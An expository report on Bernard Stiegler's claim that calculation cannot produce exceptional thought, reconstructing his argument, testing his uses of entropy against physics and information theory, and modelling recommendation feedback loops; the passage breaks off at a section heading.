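# Bernard Stiegler's argument that calculation cannot produce the exceptional

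## What does Stiegler claim about calculation and thought?

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. In the last years of his life he argued that computers work on what is probable, while thinking in the full sense produces something improbable: a theory, a work of art or an institution that nobody could have derived from the records of what came before. On this view, making a computer more powerful brings it no closer to that kind of thinking. Speaking in Shanghai on 23 November 2018, Stiegler (2018) said that "anti-anthropic bifurcation is what exceeds all calculation". A bifurcation is a turn in a system's course, here one that the system could not have calculated from its own past. "Anthropic" plays on "entropic". In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state, but Stiegler uses the word much more broadly, for the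 gradual loss of differences of any kind. "Anthropy" is his name for the entropy that human activity produces, and an anti-anthropic turn works against it.

Stiegler accepted that a program could outplay every human at some task, but he doubted that any amount of such outplaying adds up to what he called noesis. In much of his Shanghai lecture, Stiegler replied to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued in 2017 against the idea of a superhuman AI, partly on the ground that intelligence is not a single quantity like loudness. Stiegler agreed with Kelly about this, but he also thought that the whole point of making tools was to beat humans, since nobody would build a car or a bow that was slower than a person.

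### Life and works

According to *Bernard Stiegler*, a short biography from his publisher, the University of Chicago Press, Stiegler became fascinated with philosophy while in prison from 1978 to 1983 for his part in an armed robbery. He completed his doctorate under Jacques Derrida in Paris in 1993, later headed the music research institute IRCAM, and in 2006 founded a research institute on digital culture at the Centre Pompidou.

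Stiegler developed his argument about calculation in the last decade of his life, in *Automatic Society 1* (in French, 2015), a book on automation and the decline of wage labour, and in the thirteen texts of *The Neganthropocene* (2018). He also taught it to students in China, in the courses collected in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020). *Bifurcate* (2020), which he wrote with a group of researchers called the Internation Collective, turns the argument into an economic programme. He writes most plainly about probability in "Noodiversity, Technodiversity", an essay from the first weeks of the pandemic that Biennale Warszawa republished. All of these texts are hard to read. Radical Philosophy's obituary, *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020*, mentions his dense prose and a tendency to write only in neologisms, a few of which this report has to use.

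### The vocabulary

Stiegler starts from a biological observation by Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician who worked on evolution, that human beings evolve largely by making organs outside their bodies. Stiegler calls this exosomatization. A winter coat, for example, does the job of fur, but its owner can take it off, lend it or sell it. Flint tools, writing and computers are organs in the same sense, and Stiegler also counts language.

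Some of these outside organs hold memory. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had described two ways in which a mind holds on to what it hears. Someone following a sentence still has its first words in mind when the last ones arrive (primary retention), and can recall the sentence the next day (secondary retention). Stiegler added tertiary retention, which is memory held in an object, such as a shopping list, a photograph or a database. He told his Nanjing students that each of them was hearing a different lecture, because each picked out different things from his words according to what they already remembered. He even gave a formula:

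A = R3 (R/P)

For Stiegler, attention (A) is an arrangement of retentions (R) and expectations (P) that some technical memory (R3) makes possible. The symbols are shorthand and cannot be used to calculate anything. In the accompanying example, a person who rereads last week's notes understands them differently, although the notes have not changed. His confidence that recorded traces do not contain future thought seems to rest largely on experiences like this one.

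The P in the formula stands for protention, Husserl's word for anticipation. A listener who knows a tune, for example, is already waiting for its last note. In *The Neganthropocene*, Stiegler names user profiling and auto-completion as techniques that supply an expectation before the user has formed one. He emphasizes their speed, noting that nerve impulses travel at about 50 metres per second and signals in optical fibre at about 200 million, four million times as fast. But signal speed is a poor guide to how long a person or a machine takes to arrive at an idea.

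Stiegler argues that artefacts help and harm at once. He calls this double character *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both poison and remedy. He takes the word from Plato, whose Socrates warns that writing can weaken memory as well as aid it. The Nanjing lectures give the car as a modern example. People built it to get around faster, and it filled their cities with traffic jams.

Stiegler worried most about the loss of knowledge, which he called proletarianization. The term comes from Marx, but Stiegler defines the proletarian more as someone whose know-how has passed into a machine than as someone without property. A small everyday example is a driver who, after years of following a navigation app, can no longer cross town without it. In Stiegler's account, factories took over skills of making in the nineteenth century, mass media took over knowledge of how to live in the twentieth,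 and digital systems are now taking over theoretical knowledge. He thought the loss had reached the top of the financial system, and cited a statement that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, made during the financial crisis in October 2008.

Stiegler reserves noesis, an old Greek word for thinking, for thinking in the strong sense. He said in Shanghai that "all noetic intelligence is artificial", meaning that it depends on artefacts. One of his examples is thermodynamics, which Sadi Carnot began by studying steam engines that already worked. Noesis is also shared, since an insight becomes knowledge only when other people take it up, dispute it and teach it. It is intermittent too. A teacher may give the same lesson for ten years and then suddenly see the subject differently because of one pupil's question. In his 2024 article *Crediting Stiegler*, Gerald Moore calls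 this kind of life "intermittently not-inhuman". Most of the time people don't think in this strong sense, so showing that a machine usually produces routine work would not distinguish it from them.

### Lévi-Strauss's entropology

Stiegler's word "neganthropology" is a response to a pun by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. At the end of *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), Lévi-Strauss remarked that human beings, from their first breath and meal to the atomic bomb, have mostly broken down structures that will never come together again. He suggested that the study of human beings should perhaps be called "entropology", which sounds the same as "anthropology" in French.

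Stiegler replied, "I define myself as a neganthropologist". The new word builds on negentropy, or negative entropy, the order that a living thing maintains locally by drawing on its surroundings. Neganthropology would study humans as makers of artefacts that can speed up entropy or hold it back.

Stiegler accepts Lévi-Strauss's physics. Plants and animals, like humans, break down structures in order to live, and everything that any of them builds will decay. But he rejects the conclusion that what does not last counts for nothing. He replies that life is a detour on the way to decay, and that human institutions can make the detour longer or shorter. That reply seems right, and it needs no special theory of thought. Stiegler also objects that Lévi-Strauss fails to separate what is "statistically determinable" from what is "strictly and constitutively improbable" and so still open. This objection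 assumes that some events are constitutively improbable, and are not just events that nobody has yet found a way to predict. His argument about computers depends on the same assumption.

### The argument in steps

Stiegler never set the argument out in order, so the version below is a reconstruction from the texts already named.

1. Calculation derives probabilities from recorded traces.
2. The probable is the direction in which entropy tends.
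3. Noesis produces bifurcations.
4. Bifurcations exceed calculation.
5. So scaling up calculation does not yield noesis.
6. Generalized calculation also destroys the human capacity for noesis.

The machines behind step 1 are the internet platforms of the 2010s. Stiegler described a network of three and a half billion people and called their recorded behaviour "digital pheromones", as if users were ants leaving trails. Using Immanuel Kant's terms, he said that the algorithms processing those trails automate the understanding, which analyses material under given rules. In the Nanjing lectures he gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example. Reason is a separate faculty, which makes decisions and can change the rules.

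Stiegler states step 2 most clearly in the 2020 essay that Biennale Warszawa carries. He writes, "The improbable is diversity", and describes the probable as the "entropic tendency towards the elimination of the diverse". One of his cases is the 1987 stock market crash, after which the American market authorities concluded that automated trading programs needed to differ from one another, because programs that all react alike make a fall worse. The case supports the value of variety, but it does not show that calculation must destroy variety, since the proposed remedy was a wider range of programs.

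The same essay admits that the improbable includes the "black swan", the unforeseen event that may start a collapse. Improbability alone therefore cannot distinguish thought, since a random string of letters is improbable too. In the Shanghai lecture, Stiegler described how software from IRCAM once produced the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with only correct notes, and the result was unbearable. He concluded that music needs faults and accidents. But programmers can add faults, so the anecdote does not show that a program cannot produce them.

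Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, together with an unstated assumption that a computer only calculates. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to explain why calculation falls short, by linking it to sameness. If the claims about entropy turned out to be confused, Stiegler would lose that explanation but could still keep his conclusion.

For step 3, Stiegler offers the statement in *The Neganthropocene* that any noetic work produces "a bifurcation and a singular difference in becoming", one that the laws of becoming do not account for. For step 4, he offers the sentence from Shanghai, which he asserts in the closing lines of the lecture, beside the remark that no real thought thinks like any other. The 2020 essay adds, also without proof, that calculation "cannot calculate everything". The argument may also be circular. If "bifurcation" simply means a turn that nobody could have calculated, step 4 is true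 by definition, and the argument depends on step 3, where Stiegler would have to show that an achievement such as Carnot's really was a turn of that sort. If the word means only a turn that changes the rules of a field, step 4 becomes a claim about what machines can do, and a machine could refute it by making such a turn.

Step 5 rules out only that calculation could produce new thought by itself, however large the system doing it. Stiegler holds that noesis always needs artefacts, so his argument allows that a person working with a computer can think something new.

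### The claim in principle and the social claim

Steps 1 to 5 concern what calculation is in principle, while step 6 concerns what happens to people who live under it. Step 6 comes from the same closing passage in Shanghai, where Stiegler says that the generalization of calculation "destroys this locality". He uses "locality" to mean a bounded place, group or organism that keeps itself different from its surroundings. Roughly, the idea is that people who accept ready-made expectations and automated decisions stop exercising their own judgement, and in time lose the knowledge it required. He cites earlier versions of this worry from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the division of labour makes workers' minds torpid, and from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who feared a "fascist ant-state".

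Either claim could be true without the other. If machines turn out to be capable of noesis, people might still hand their thinking over to them and forget how to do it, in which case step 6 holds and step 5 fails. A society could also use machines for drudgery, keep teaching and debating, and think as well as before, even if machines never become capable of noesis.

Stiegler allowed for that second outcome. In the Shanghai lecture he calls it "entirely possible" to use algorithms to hold back entropy, provided that designers change the data structures and make automation serve collective deliberation, within an economy that rewards this. He was involved in a programme to try this in Plaine Commune, a group of suburbs north of Paris. Step 6 therefore depends on how people build and pay for their machines, while step 5, if true, applies to every machine that only calculates. The work that machines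 produce is evidence about the claim in principle (step 5), and changes in the people who use them are evidence about the social claim (step 6).

Stiegler did not always keep the two apart, and the tone of his late texts makes it harder for readers to separate them. Moore discusses the charge that Stiegler was dogmatically certain of his own arguments while attacking computational capitalism for its pursuit of certainty. The charge applies more to step 4 than to step 6, where he at least says what would have to change for him to be wrong.

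Stiegler died on 5 August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The artificial intelligence he discusses in these texts consists of recommendation systems, user profiles, trading software and a Go program. Every application of his argument to language models is by other people.

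## Which kind of entropy does the argument speak of?

Step 2 of the argument is that entropy tends towards the probable. For a gas in a sealed box, this is close to a textbook statement. Stiegler applies it to languages, habits and ideas, where its truth depends on which entropy he means, because physicists, engineers and biologists have defined entropy and its supposed opposites in different ways.

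### Counting arrangements

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy" in the 1860s, after years of work on why steam engines waste so much heat. *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland* (Popovic, 2017) traces the concept from there through its many later uses. By Clausius's definition, a body that takes in heat Q at absolute temperature T gains entropy Q/T, provided the transfer is reversible. Suppose 600 joules flow from a large hot object at 600 kelvin to a large cool one at 300 kelvin. The hot object loses 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the cool one gains 2, so total entropy rises by 1. The total energy is unchanged, but less of it can drive an engine.

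Ludwig Boltzmann explained the increase by counting. In modern notation his formula is

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a system's overall state, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant of about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Four numbered molecules in a box, each in either the left or the right half, can be arranged in 16 ways. Only one arrangement has all four molecules on the left, while six have two on each side. If we count only positions, the all-left state has an entropy of k ln 1, which is zero, and the even split has an entropy of k ln 6, or about 1.79k. If the molecules move at random, the even split turns up six times as often as the all-left state. With 100 molecules, the even split has about 10²⁹ arrangements and the all-left state still has one, so a gas that starts on the left spreads out and in practice never goes back.

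The first chapter of *Bifurcate* (Stiegler, 2021), which Stiegler wrote with scientists, illustrates this with a drop of ink in water, which spreads until nobody can tell where it fell. The chapter also applies the idea to metals. Using copper, for example, destroys none of its atoms but scatters what a mine once held in one place, making it much harder to use.

"Probable" here describes overall states. Each of the 16 arrangements in the box is equally likely, and "all on the left" is improbable only because so few arrangements count as that state. The law that entropy does not decrease holds only for an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings.

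### Measuring unpredictability

In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a noisy channel needs in order to carry a message. He defined a quantity that he also called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, p is the probability of each, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If someone uses four email sign-offs equally often, the entropy is 2 bits per sign-off. If her email program starts to suggest one of them, and she comes to use it 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. If she always accepts the suggestion, it is zero.

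Shannon's formula resembles the one physicists use when arrangements are not equally likely. That formula, Willard Gibbs's version of Boltzmann's, is S = −k Σ p ln p, and it differs from Shannon's only in the constant and the base of the logarithm. The constant ties the physical quantity to heat and temperature, whereas anyone can compute Shannon's entropy for any list of probabilities, including one for sign-offs. Popovic retells a joke in which the mathematician John von Neumann advises Shannon to name his baby after Clausius's son, Entropy, and people then spend years mixing up the two boys.

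The first chapter of *Bifurcate* confuses entropy with the information carried by a single outcome. It claims that a string such as "qqqq…" carries the most information in Shannon's sense, because q is the least probable letter. A single outcome with probability p does carry −log₂ p bits, often called its surprisal. In English, roughly one letter in a thousand is a q, so each q has a surprisal of about 10 bits, against an average of a little over 4 for all letters. But entropy is that average, and a source that prints only q has an entropy of zero because the next letter is certain. *Anthropocene, exosomatization and negentropy*, a shorter version of the chapter by Montévil, Stiegler and colleagues, makes the same claim about a constant string of binary digits. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the claim is wrong even for surprisal, because all strings of the same length then have the same surprisal.

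The slip matters because the chapter is about more than letters. Stiegler's argument also moves between the improbability of one thing, such as a new theory, and the unpredictability of a whole population, such as what people in a country say and do. These are different, because a very predictable population can still contain one very surprising event.

### Negative entropy

In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how living things stay orderly in a world where disorder grows, and answered that they feed on "negative entropy". *Entropie, Neguentropie et Anti-entropie*, a 2023 article by the biologist Chollat-Namy and the mathematician Longo, sets out his reasoning. Schrödinger wrote entropy as k log D, where D measures disorder. The reciprocal, 1/D, then measures order, and k log(1/D) is entropy with a minus sign. Life on Earth gets its negative entropy mainly from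 sunlight, which has much less entropy than the heat radiation that the planet sends back into space. Schrödinger added in a note that by negative entropy he meant free energy, the energy available for work.

Léon Brillouin, another physicist, shortened the phrase to "negentropy" and connected it with information. He was thinking of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a tiny door to let the fast ones through one way and the slow ones the other. The demon seems to reduce entropy merely by knowing which molecules are fast. Brillouin showed that it would have to make measurements, which would also produce entropy. Others later treated negentropy and Shannon's information as the same thing. Chollat-Namy and Longo call this an abuse, and say that Brillouin contributed to it knowingly and with some humour. They point out that the two formulas differ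 by a constant with a physical dimension, and that a metre and a second also differ in dimension.

Popovic objects to negentropy itself. By the third law of thermodynamics, a perfect crystal at absolute zero has an entropy of zero, and everything else has more, so an amount of entropy can't be negative. He concludes that Schrödinger's concept seems to have no physical sense. This is right about amounts, but a change in entropy can certainly be negative. Ilya Prigogine, a chemist who extended thermodynamics to open systems, split the change into two parts:

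dS = dₑS + dᵢS

The first term is the entropy that the system exchanges with its surroundings, which can be positive or negative. The second is the entropy that processes inside the system produce, which is never negative. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat at around 300 kelvin, which carries away roughly a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy every second. This lets the body keep producing entropy without accumulating it. Negentropy makes sense as a name for this exchange, or for Schrödinger's free energy.

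Stiegler knew of the difficulty. Lynes's *After Biodeconstruction in the Neganthropocene* quotes a note from *The Neganthropocene* in which Stiegler concedes that "there can be no negative entropy", on the grounds that entropy increases irreversibly and a negative entropy would imply that it could run backwards. This is a weaker reason than Popovic's, since entropy does fall locally whenever a freezer makes ice, though it rises by more in the kitchen. Stiegler put it better in a 2019 lecture in Nanjing, where he said that life can limit and postpone entropy in one place for a time. He continued to use "negentropy", but thought "anti-entropy" was more precise.

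### Anti-entropy

Francis Bailly and Giuseppe Longo introduced anti-entropy into biology in 2009, and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil later developed it with Longo. They wanted a new term because low entropy is a poor description of being alive. Cooling an animal lowers its entropy and, past a certain point, kills it. A great ice age would lower the Earth's entropy and destroy much of its life. Living things also need some processes that raise entropy, such as diffusion, which carries a compound from where a cell makes it to where it is useful.

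Anti-entropy refers to biological organization instead. According to the first chapter of *Bifurcate*, an organism maintains its anti-entropy by constantly renewing its parts and the relations between them, and produces anti-entropy when it develops a new kind of organ or function that nobody could have listed in advance. A part has a function only in relation to a whole, so a heart on a table has no function, even though it has the same shape as in the body.

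Anti-entropy therefore differs from negentropy. Chollat-Namy and Longo note that equal amounts of entropy and negentropy add up to zero, whereas entropy and anti-entropy coexist and contribute to each other. When a cell divides, the two daughter cells are never quite identical. This small disorder is entropic in the physical sense, and it also gives tissues and species some of their variety. In the biology Stiegler borrowed from, then, a certain amount of entropy helps to produce diversity, which is hard to reconcile with his habit of treating entropy as a threat to it.

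Bailly and Longo first tried to measure anti-entropy by counting anatomical features, such as folds, types of tissue and the nodes in a network of neurons. But an early cancerous tumour in a milk duct can have more channels and a more intricate boundary than the healthy duct, and so score higher, even though it blocks the duct and the tissue no longer functions. Chollat-Namy and Longo now distinguish structural anti-entropy, which one could measure on a dead animal, from functional anti-entropy, which depends on a working organism. They admit that the concept still needs a lot of development.

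The theory behind the word is extended criticality. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, and near that temperature a change in one spot can affect the alignment of atoms far away. Physicists call such a point critical, and in their theories it is usually a single exact value. Bailly and Longo propose that an organism is in this sort of critical state throughout its life, across a range of values. Its parts depend closely on one another and on the whole, so a failing kidney soon affects the heart. The body has to keep rebuilding that arrangement, as it does when a wound forms a scar.

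Norbert Wiener had used "anti-entropic" more broadly. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that organisms and machines can both be local processes that work against entropy. A thermostat, for instance, uses feedback to keep a warm room from cooling to the outdoor temperature. In his Nanjing lecture, Stiegler sided with Bailly and Longo against Wiener. He quoted Longo's argument that people build machines by piling up simple parts, such as screws, chips or bits, while the parts of an organism form and re-form together. Longo also argues that a program is independent of its material, since the same software can run on another computer, whereas a frog's life cannot be separated from its particular membranes and DNA.

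These differences between frogs and computers seem real and are good grounds for saying that a computer is not alive. They do not settle whether something that is not alive can produce a new theory. Bailly and Longo define anti-entropy by the way organisms are organized, so present-day machines lack it more or less by definition. Stiegler would need a further argument to draw a conclusion about thought from this, especially as he holds that thinking itself depends on artefacts.

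In the same lecture, Stiegler complained at length that information theory, cybernetics, systems theory and complexity theory had all taken over the word "entropy", and that most attempts to formalize the human sciences in this way had been disasters. Popular writers had made it worse, for instance by confusing organisms with Prigogine's "dissipative structures", which are patterns that last only as long as energy flows through them, such as the rolling cells in a pan of hot oil. The mathematician René Thom attacked this fashion in 1980, and by Stiegler's account scholars then largely left entropy to the physicists. Stiegler thought that was a mistake too, and wanted to bring the concept back into the study of society with better definitions.

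### Anthropy, neganthropy and anti-anthropy

In the introduction to *Bifurcate*, Stiegler defines three forms of anthropy, the human share of entropy: thermodynamic (dissipated energy), biological (fewer species) and informational (data and computation replacing knowledge). The book's lexicon, by Anne Alombert and Michał Krzykawski, adds the loss of cultural and social diversity.

Only the thermodynamic form is entropy in Clausius's sense. A computer that draws 1,000 watts in a room at 300 kelvin adds about 3.3 joules per kelvin to its surroundings every second. This is a real environmental harm, but the figure is the same whether the computer is printing clichés or a new proof, so it cannot support a claim about thought.

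Neganthropy is the order that knowledge and institutions maintain against anthropy. According to the lexicon, knowledge tends to turn into dogma and institutions tend to become closed. Anti-anthropy is the occasional act that reopens them. For example, hospital procedures that preserve what staff have learned about preventing infections are neganthropic. After some years, people tick the boxes without thinking, and the same procedures start to do harm. Then a nurse asks why the infections have come back, her colleagues argue about it, and the hospital changes its rules. Her question and what follows are anti-anthropic. Stiegler told his students that anti-anthropy is intermittent, whereas neganthropy can survive as an empty form.

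In these terms, the noesis of step 3 is closer to anti-anthropy than to neganthropy. Stiegler can therefore answer the obvious objection that a database is very orderly by agreeing and adding that order alone is not enough for noesis.

### Does entropy tend towards the probable?

The lexicon describes entropy in the broad sense as "the tendency for the probable to eliminate the improbable". Neither formula supports this as a general claim about people's choices.

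By Shannon's measure, Stiegler has the sign of entropy wrong. A program that makes sign-offs more predictable lowers their entropy, yet he would call the result entropic. Boltzmann's way of counting does not support him either. If 100 people each pick one of two words by tossing a coin, a nearly even split is overwhelmingly likely, and only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes have everyone using the same word. By this count, a society in which everybody talks alike is highly improbable, and something other than chance must have produced it.

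Still, the ink in the water resembles what worried Stiegler. The ink and the clear water start in different places, but as they mix, the difference between places disappears, until every spoonful looks the same. *Bifurcate* describes this loss when it says that globalization raises entropy by eliminating "local specificities". The loss can be measured, although he did not define it this way.

Suppose people in one town call a bread roll a "cob" and people in another call it a "barm". A researcher records equal numbers of remarks in each town. If she doesn't know where a remark comes from, she has a one-in-two chance of guessing the word, so H(word) is 1 bit. Once she knows the town, she knows the word, so H(word given town) is 0. The difference, 1 bit, is the mutual information between town and word, which is the amount that knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

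The towns could become alike in two ways. People might move between them until both towns use both words equally, or a spelling checker might change every "barm" to "cob".

| Situation | H(word) | H(word given town) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each town uses only its own word | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each town uses its own word 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both towns use both words equally | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
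| Both towns use only "cob" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the words mix, unpredictability rises within each town, as with the ink, but when one word wins, overall unpredictability falls to zero. Stiegler would call both results entropic, though no entropy in the table rises in both cases. The mutual information, however, falls from 1 bit to 0 in both. If "entropic" means "tending to remove differences between localities", his usage is consistent, and the low Shannon entropy of a predictable population no longer contradicts it.

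With this repair, step 2 is no longer a law. Suppose that an app learns each town's habits and suggests only the local word. Every speaker becomes perfectly predictable, yet the full bit of local difference survives. The app might even restore it in towns where the words had begun to mix. So a system that works entirely with probabilities can preserve differences or wipe them out, depending on what its designers tell it to do. We have to measure whether real systems remove local difference, because we can't deduce it from the second law of thermodynamics.

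Mutual information also treats all differences alike. Two towns that believe different false rumours score 1 bit, as do two towns with different good ways of baking. Nor does it measure novelty. Towns that repeat their own words for a thousand years still score 1 bit even if nobody has a new idea, and a brilliant new word that both towns adopt adds nothing to the score. The measure captures part of what Stiegler meant by neganthropy but none of anti-anthropy, the part his claim about thought depends on most.

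### Is social entropy only a metaphor?

A physicist might say that Stiegler was never talking about entropy. Popovic does not discuss Stiegler, but he complains that writers in many fields use the word because it sounds impressive and nobody feels sure enough of its meaning to challenge them. *Stiegler's Ecological Thought* says that Stiegler "adopts the language of thermodynamics" to describe a human world that has closed itself off and has nowhere left to draw energy from. Taken literally, that picture is wrong, because neither the Earth nor a platform is an isolated system. The Earth receives sunlight, and a platform constantly takes in new material from its users.

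Stiegler does not seem to have meant "entropy" as a figure of speech. Bishop (2023), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, calls Stiegler's late way of modelling technology "anti-analogic", and the first chapter of *Bifurcate* proposes to "extend and transpose" the concepts of entropy and anti-entropy to human affairs. Longo and Chollat-Namy give this some support when they suggest in passing that anti-entropy suits whatever is organized and has a history. Their examples include social structures as well as organisms.

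Stiegler comes closest to answering this question in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, where he says that negentropy always depends on an observer and on a locality in space and time, and that "what appears entropic from one angle is negentropic from another angle". If a city keeps its streets clean by trucking its rubbish to a village, people in the city see more order and people in the village see less.

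This kind of relativity is not a problem in itself. Even Boltzmann's W depends on which features someone counts as part of the overall state. Many orders of a pack of cards have the red ones on top, but only one matches a given exact sequence. Once physicists agree on the relevant features, such as temperature and pressure, they can measure heat and get the same number. But nobody has settled which features of a society are relevant. The two-town example gives a definite answer only because it specifies in advance what counts as a town and which word to listen for. The answer could be different with households in place of towns, or songs in place of words.

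Stiegler admitted this. In the same passage he says the problem with his view of the future is how to evaluate or measure negentropy, and he doesn't solve it. The gap matters more for him than it would for most philosophers, because he wanted negentropy to become the standard for all economic value. He also proposed paying people an income on condition that they contribute to "neganthropic" projects, which would require someone to decide which projects qualify.

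Stiegler describes knowledge as a collective way of defining what is negentropic in a given field, and *Bifurcate* recommends combining numerical indicators with local deliberation. That may be a sensible way to run a public fund, but a definition people decide on together doesn't have the authority of physics. Two assemblies could deliberate carefully about the same platform and reach opposite verdicts, and Stiegler offers no rule for choosing between them.

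## How is calculation supposed to remove the improbable?

If internet platforms wear away the differences between people, the reason must lie in how the platforms work, because the second law of thermodynamics does not force this result. Stiegler's explanation is a loop in which people leave records of what they do, software uses those records to predict what they will do next, and the prediction reaches them early enough to change what they do.

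### From trace to suggestion

When a woman plays slow piano music in an app on Monday morning, it stores the title, the time and how long she listened. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler points out that users produce and capture such traces themselves.

Next, the software sorts the records into categories. Stiegler describes the computer as "an artificial organ of automated categorization", which makes new records out of old ones. The software might use the woman's plays to give her a label such as "calm, weekday mornings", which nobody typed in. It then compares her with other people under the same label to compute what she is likely to play next.

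On Tuesday the app uses the result to suggest a calm playlist when she opens it, before she has thought about music. This step matters most to Stiegler because it affects her protention, the expectation she would otherwise have formed from her own memories. Stiegler says in his sixth Nanjing lecture of 2019 that "automatic protentions" now replace people's own.

She taps the playlist because it is there, and the app records another calm weekday morning. The prediction has helped produce the evidence that supports it, and nobody can tell from that record alone whether she would have chosen the playlist without the suggestion.

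Stiegler saw the same loop in language. He told his students that auto-completion and auto-correction start from averages and were reshaping several hundred languages. He blamed them for a decline in spelling that he thought had reached senior managers, but he gave no figures. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how AI affects people's writing.

### Two songs

How much such a loop narrows people's choices depends on its details. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people each play one of two songs every week. In the first week, 600 play song A and 400 play song B. The app then divides its suggestions between the songs according to the previous week's plays, and everyone plays what the app suggests.

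If the app divides its suggestions in proportion to plays, A gets 60% of them and 600 people play A again. The app predicts perfectly, and B keeps its 400 listeners.

Now suppose that the app favours the leader more than that. Perhaps it puts A at the top of a list, where songs attract extra clicks. If the effect is the same as squaring the number of plays, A's share in the second week is

600² / (600² + 400²) ≈ 0.69

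The ratio of A's plays to B's starts at 1.5 and is squared every week, rising to 2.25, 5.1, 25.6 and then 657. By the fifth week, B has one or two listeners left.

Real listeners sometimes ignore suggestions. The table shows what happens to A if some of them do and split evenly between the songs.

| Rule for suggestions | Who follows them | A's share in weeks 1 to 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
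| Proportional to plays | Everyone | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60% | 60% |
| Plays squared | Everyone | 60, 69, 84, 96, 99.8% | 100% |
| Plays squared | 80% of listeners | 60, 65, 72, 80, 85% | 89% |
| Plays squared | 40% of listeners | 60, 58, 56, 55, 54% | 50% |

With the squared rule, A's early lead fades if fewer than half of the listeners follow the app. With the proportional rule, even a small group of independent listeners eventually brings the songs back to an even split.

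Even under the proportional rule, chance can eliminate a song. If everyone follows the app and each listener gets a random suggestion, with the probability of A equal to its share of last week's plays, the shares change at random from week to week until one song reaches zero and never comes back. With 1,000 listeners, this takes about 26 years on average. If the app instead counts all plays since the first week, the shares settle close to where they started.

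So the loop ends quickly with a single song only if the app gives the leading song an extra push and nearly everyone goes along with it. Stiegler stated neither assumption. He cited a mathematical analysis by John Pfaltz of the University of Virginia, who found that social networks become less complex as they keep changing and called this "a kind of entropy". But we can't infer what a network's members listen to or think from a result about its structure.

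A third song comes closer to what Stiegler feared. Someone uploads song C. Since nobody has played it yet, neither rule suggests it, and if everyone follows the app, nobody ever hears it, even if A and B stay at 60% and 40% forever. A loop that runs only on past plays therefore shuts out anything new. However, the app's designers could add a rule that gives every new song fifty trial plays, and that rule would also be a calculation.

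### Profiles without an average

Stiegler took much of his picture of platforms from the Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns. They coined the term "algorithmic governmentality", adapting Michel Foucault's word for how authorities steer people's conduct. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), they describe big data as moving away from statistics built around the "average man" and trying to capture social reality directly.

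Rouvroy explained the difference in a debate with Stiegler in Paris in October 2014, published in English as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). Traditional statisticians often ignored points far from the average as noise. Data miners want those points because unusual behaviour helps them build more profiles. In the song example, this would mean running a separate loop for each listener. Each of a thousand listeners could then settle into a very predictable habit without becoming at all like the others.

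This fits badly with Stiegler's complaint about averages. Rouvroy's own account of how the improbable disappears relies on timing. She distinguishes prevention, which acts on the causes of an event, from pre-emption, which changes people's surroundings so that certain things can or cannot happen. One of her examples is Amazon's patented system for shipping goods before the customer has finished ordering them. Another is an insurer that searches online forums for signs that a customer is suffering domestic violence, and raises her premium or refuses to insure her life. The insurer treats her as almost dead already, although she may leave her partner and live to ninety.

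Rouvroy calls what gets lost here "the excess of the possible on the probable". People can fail to do what they are likely to do, and they can disobey. A passenger who travels without a ticket can argue in court that the rule was unfair, but she loses that chance if a locked gate keeps her from travelling.

I find no need for averages, or for entropy, in this argument, and it is stronger for that.

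 It concerns who gets to act first, though, and leaves open whether software could come up with anything new.

Stiegler admired this work but disagreed with Rouvroy on one point. She held that some things escape digitization, among them pity and the many past projects that people never carried out. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitized, and that the question is whether it can be reduced to a calculation. Anyone can scan a love letter and count its words, for example, but no one can tell from the count what the writer meant.

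He also thought government by algorithm would destroy itself. He cited Frédéric Kaplan's argument that Google makes money from language while reducing its variety, and so depletes the resource it depends on.

### Understanding and reason

A playlist that arrives too early might spoil someone's taste in music without harming her ability to think. Stiegler uses Kant's distinction between understanding and reason to argue that calculation can harm thinking too. Bank software that sorts loan applicants by their chance of repaying performs the function of understanding. It takes reason to ask what the bank's loans are for, and whether it should sort people this way at all.

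Stiegler told Rouvroy that Kant would not have minded automating the understanding, since Leibniz had already designed a calculating machine. Stiegler worried that the understanding had grown out of proportion to reason, and in his Shanghai lecture he calls algorithms a "hypertrophy of the understanding". He argues that analysis now runs so fast that it bypasses reason. For example, software can make a decision thousands of times before a committee meets to discuss it.

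This is a real problem, but institutions can sometimes slow the machines down. For instance, US stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to think.

Stiegler also separates the understanding from reason more sharply than Kant did. He pairs the understanding with analysis and reason with synthesis, or combining things into a new whole. Kant, however, thought that the understanding also performs synthesis, since it combines separate impressions into a single object. Stiegler knew this, and his 2019 lecture discusses what Kant called the synthesis of recognition. A program that picks out a face in a photograph arguably does some of this combining. So even if software has taken over the understanding, it doesn't follow that software only analyses.

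### *The End of Theory*

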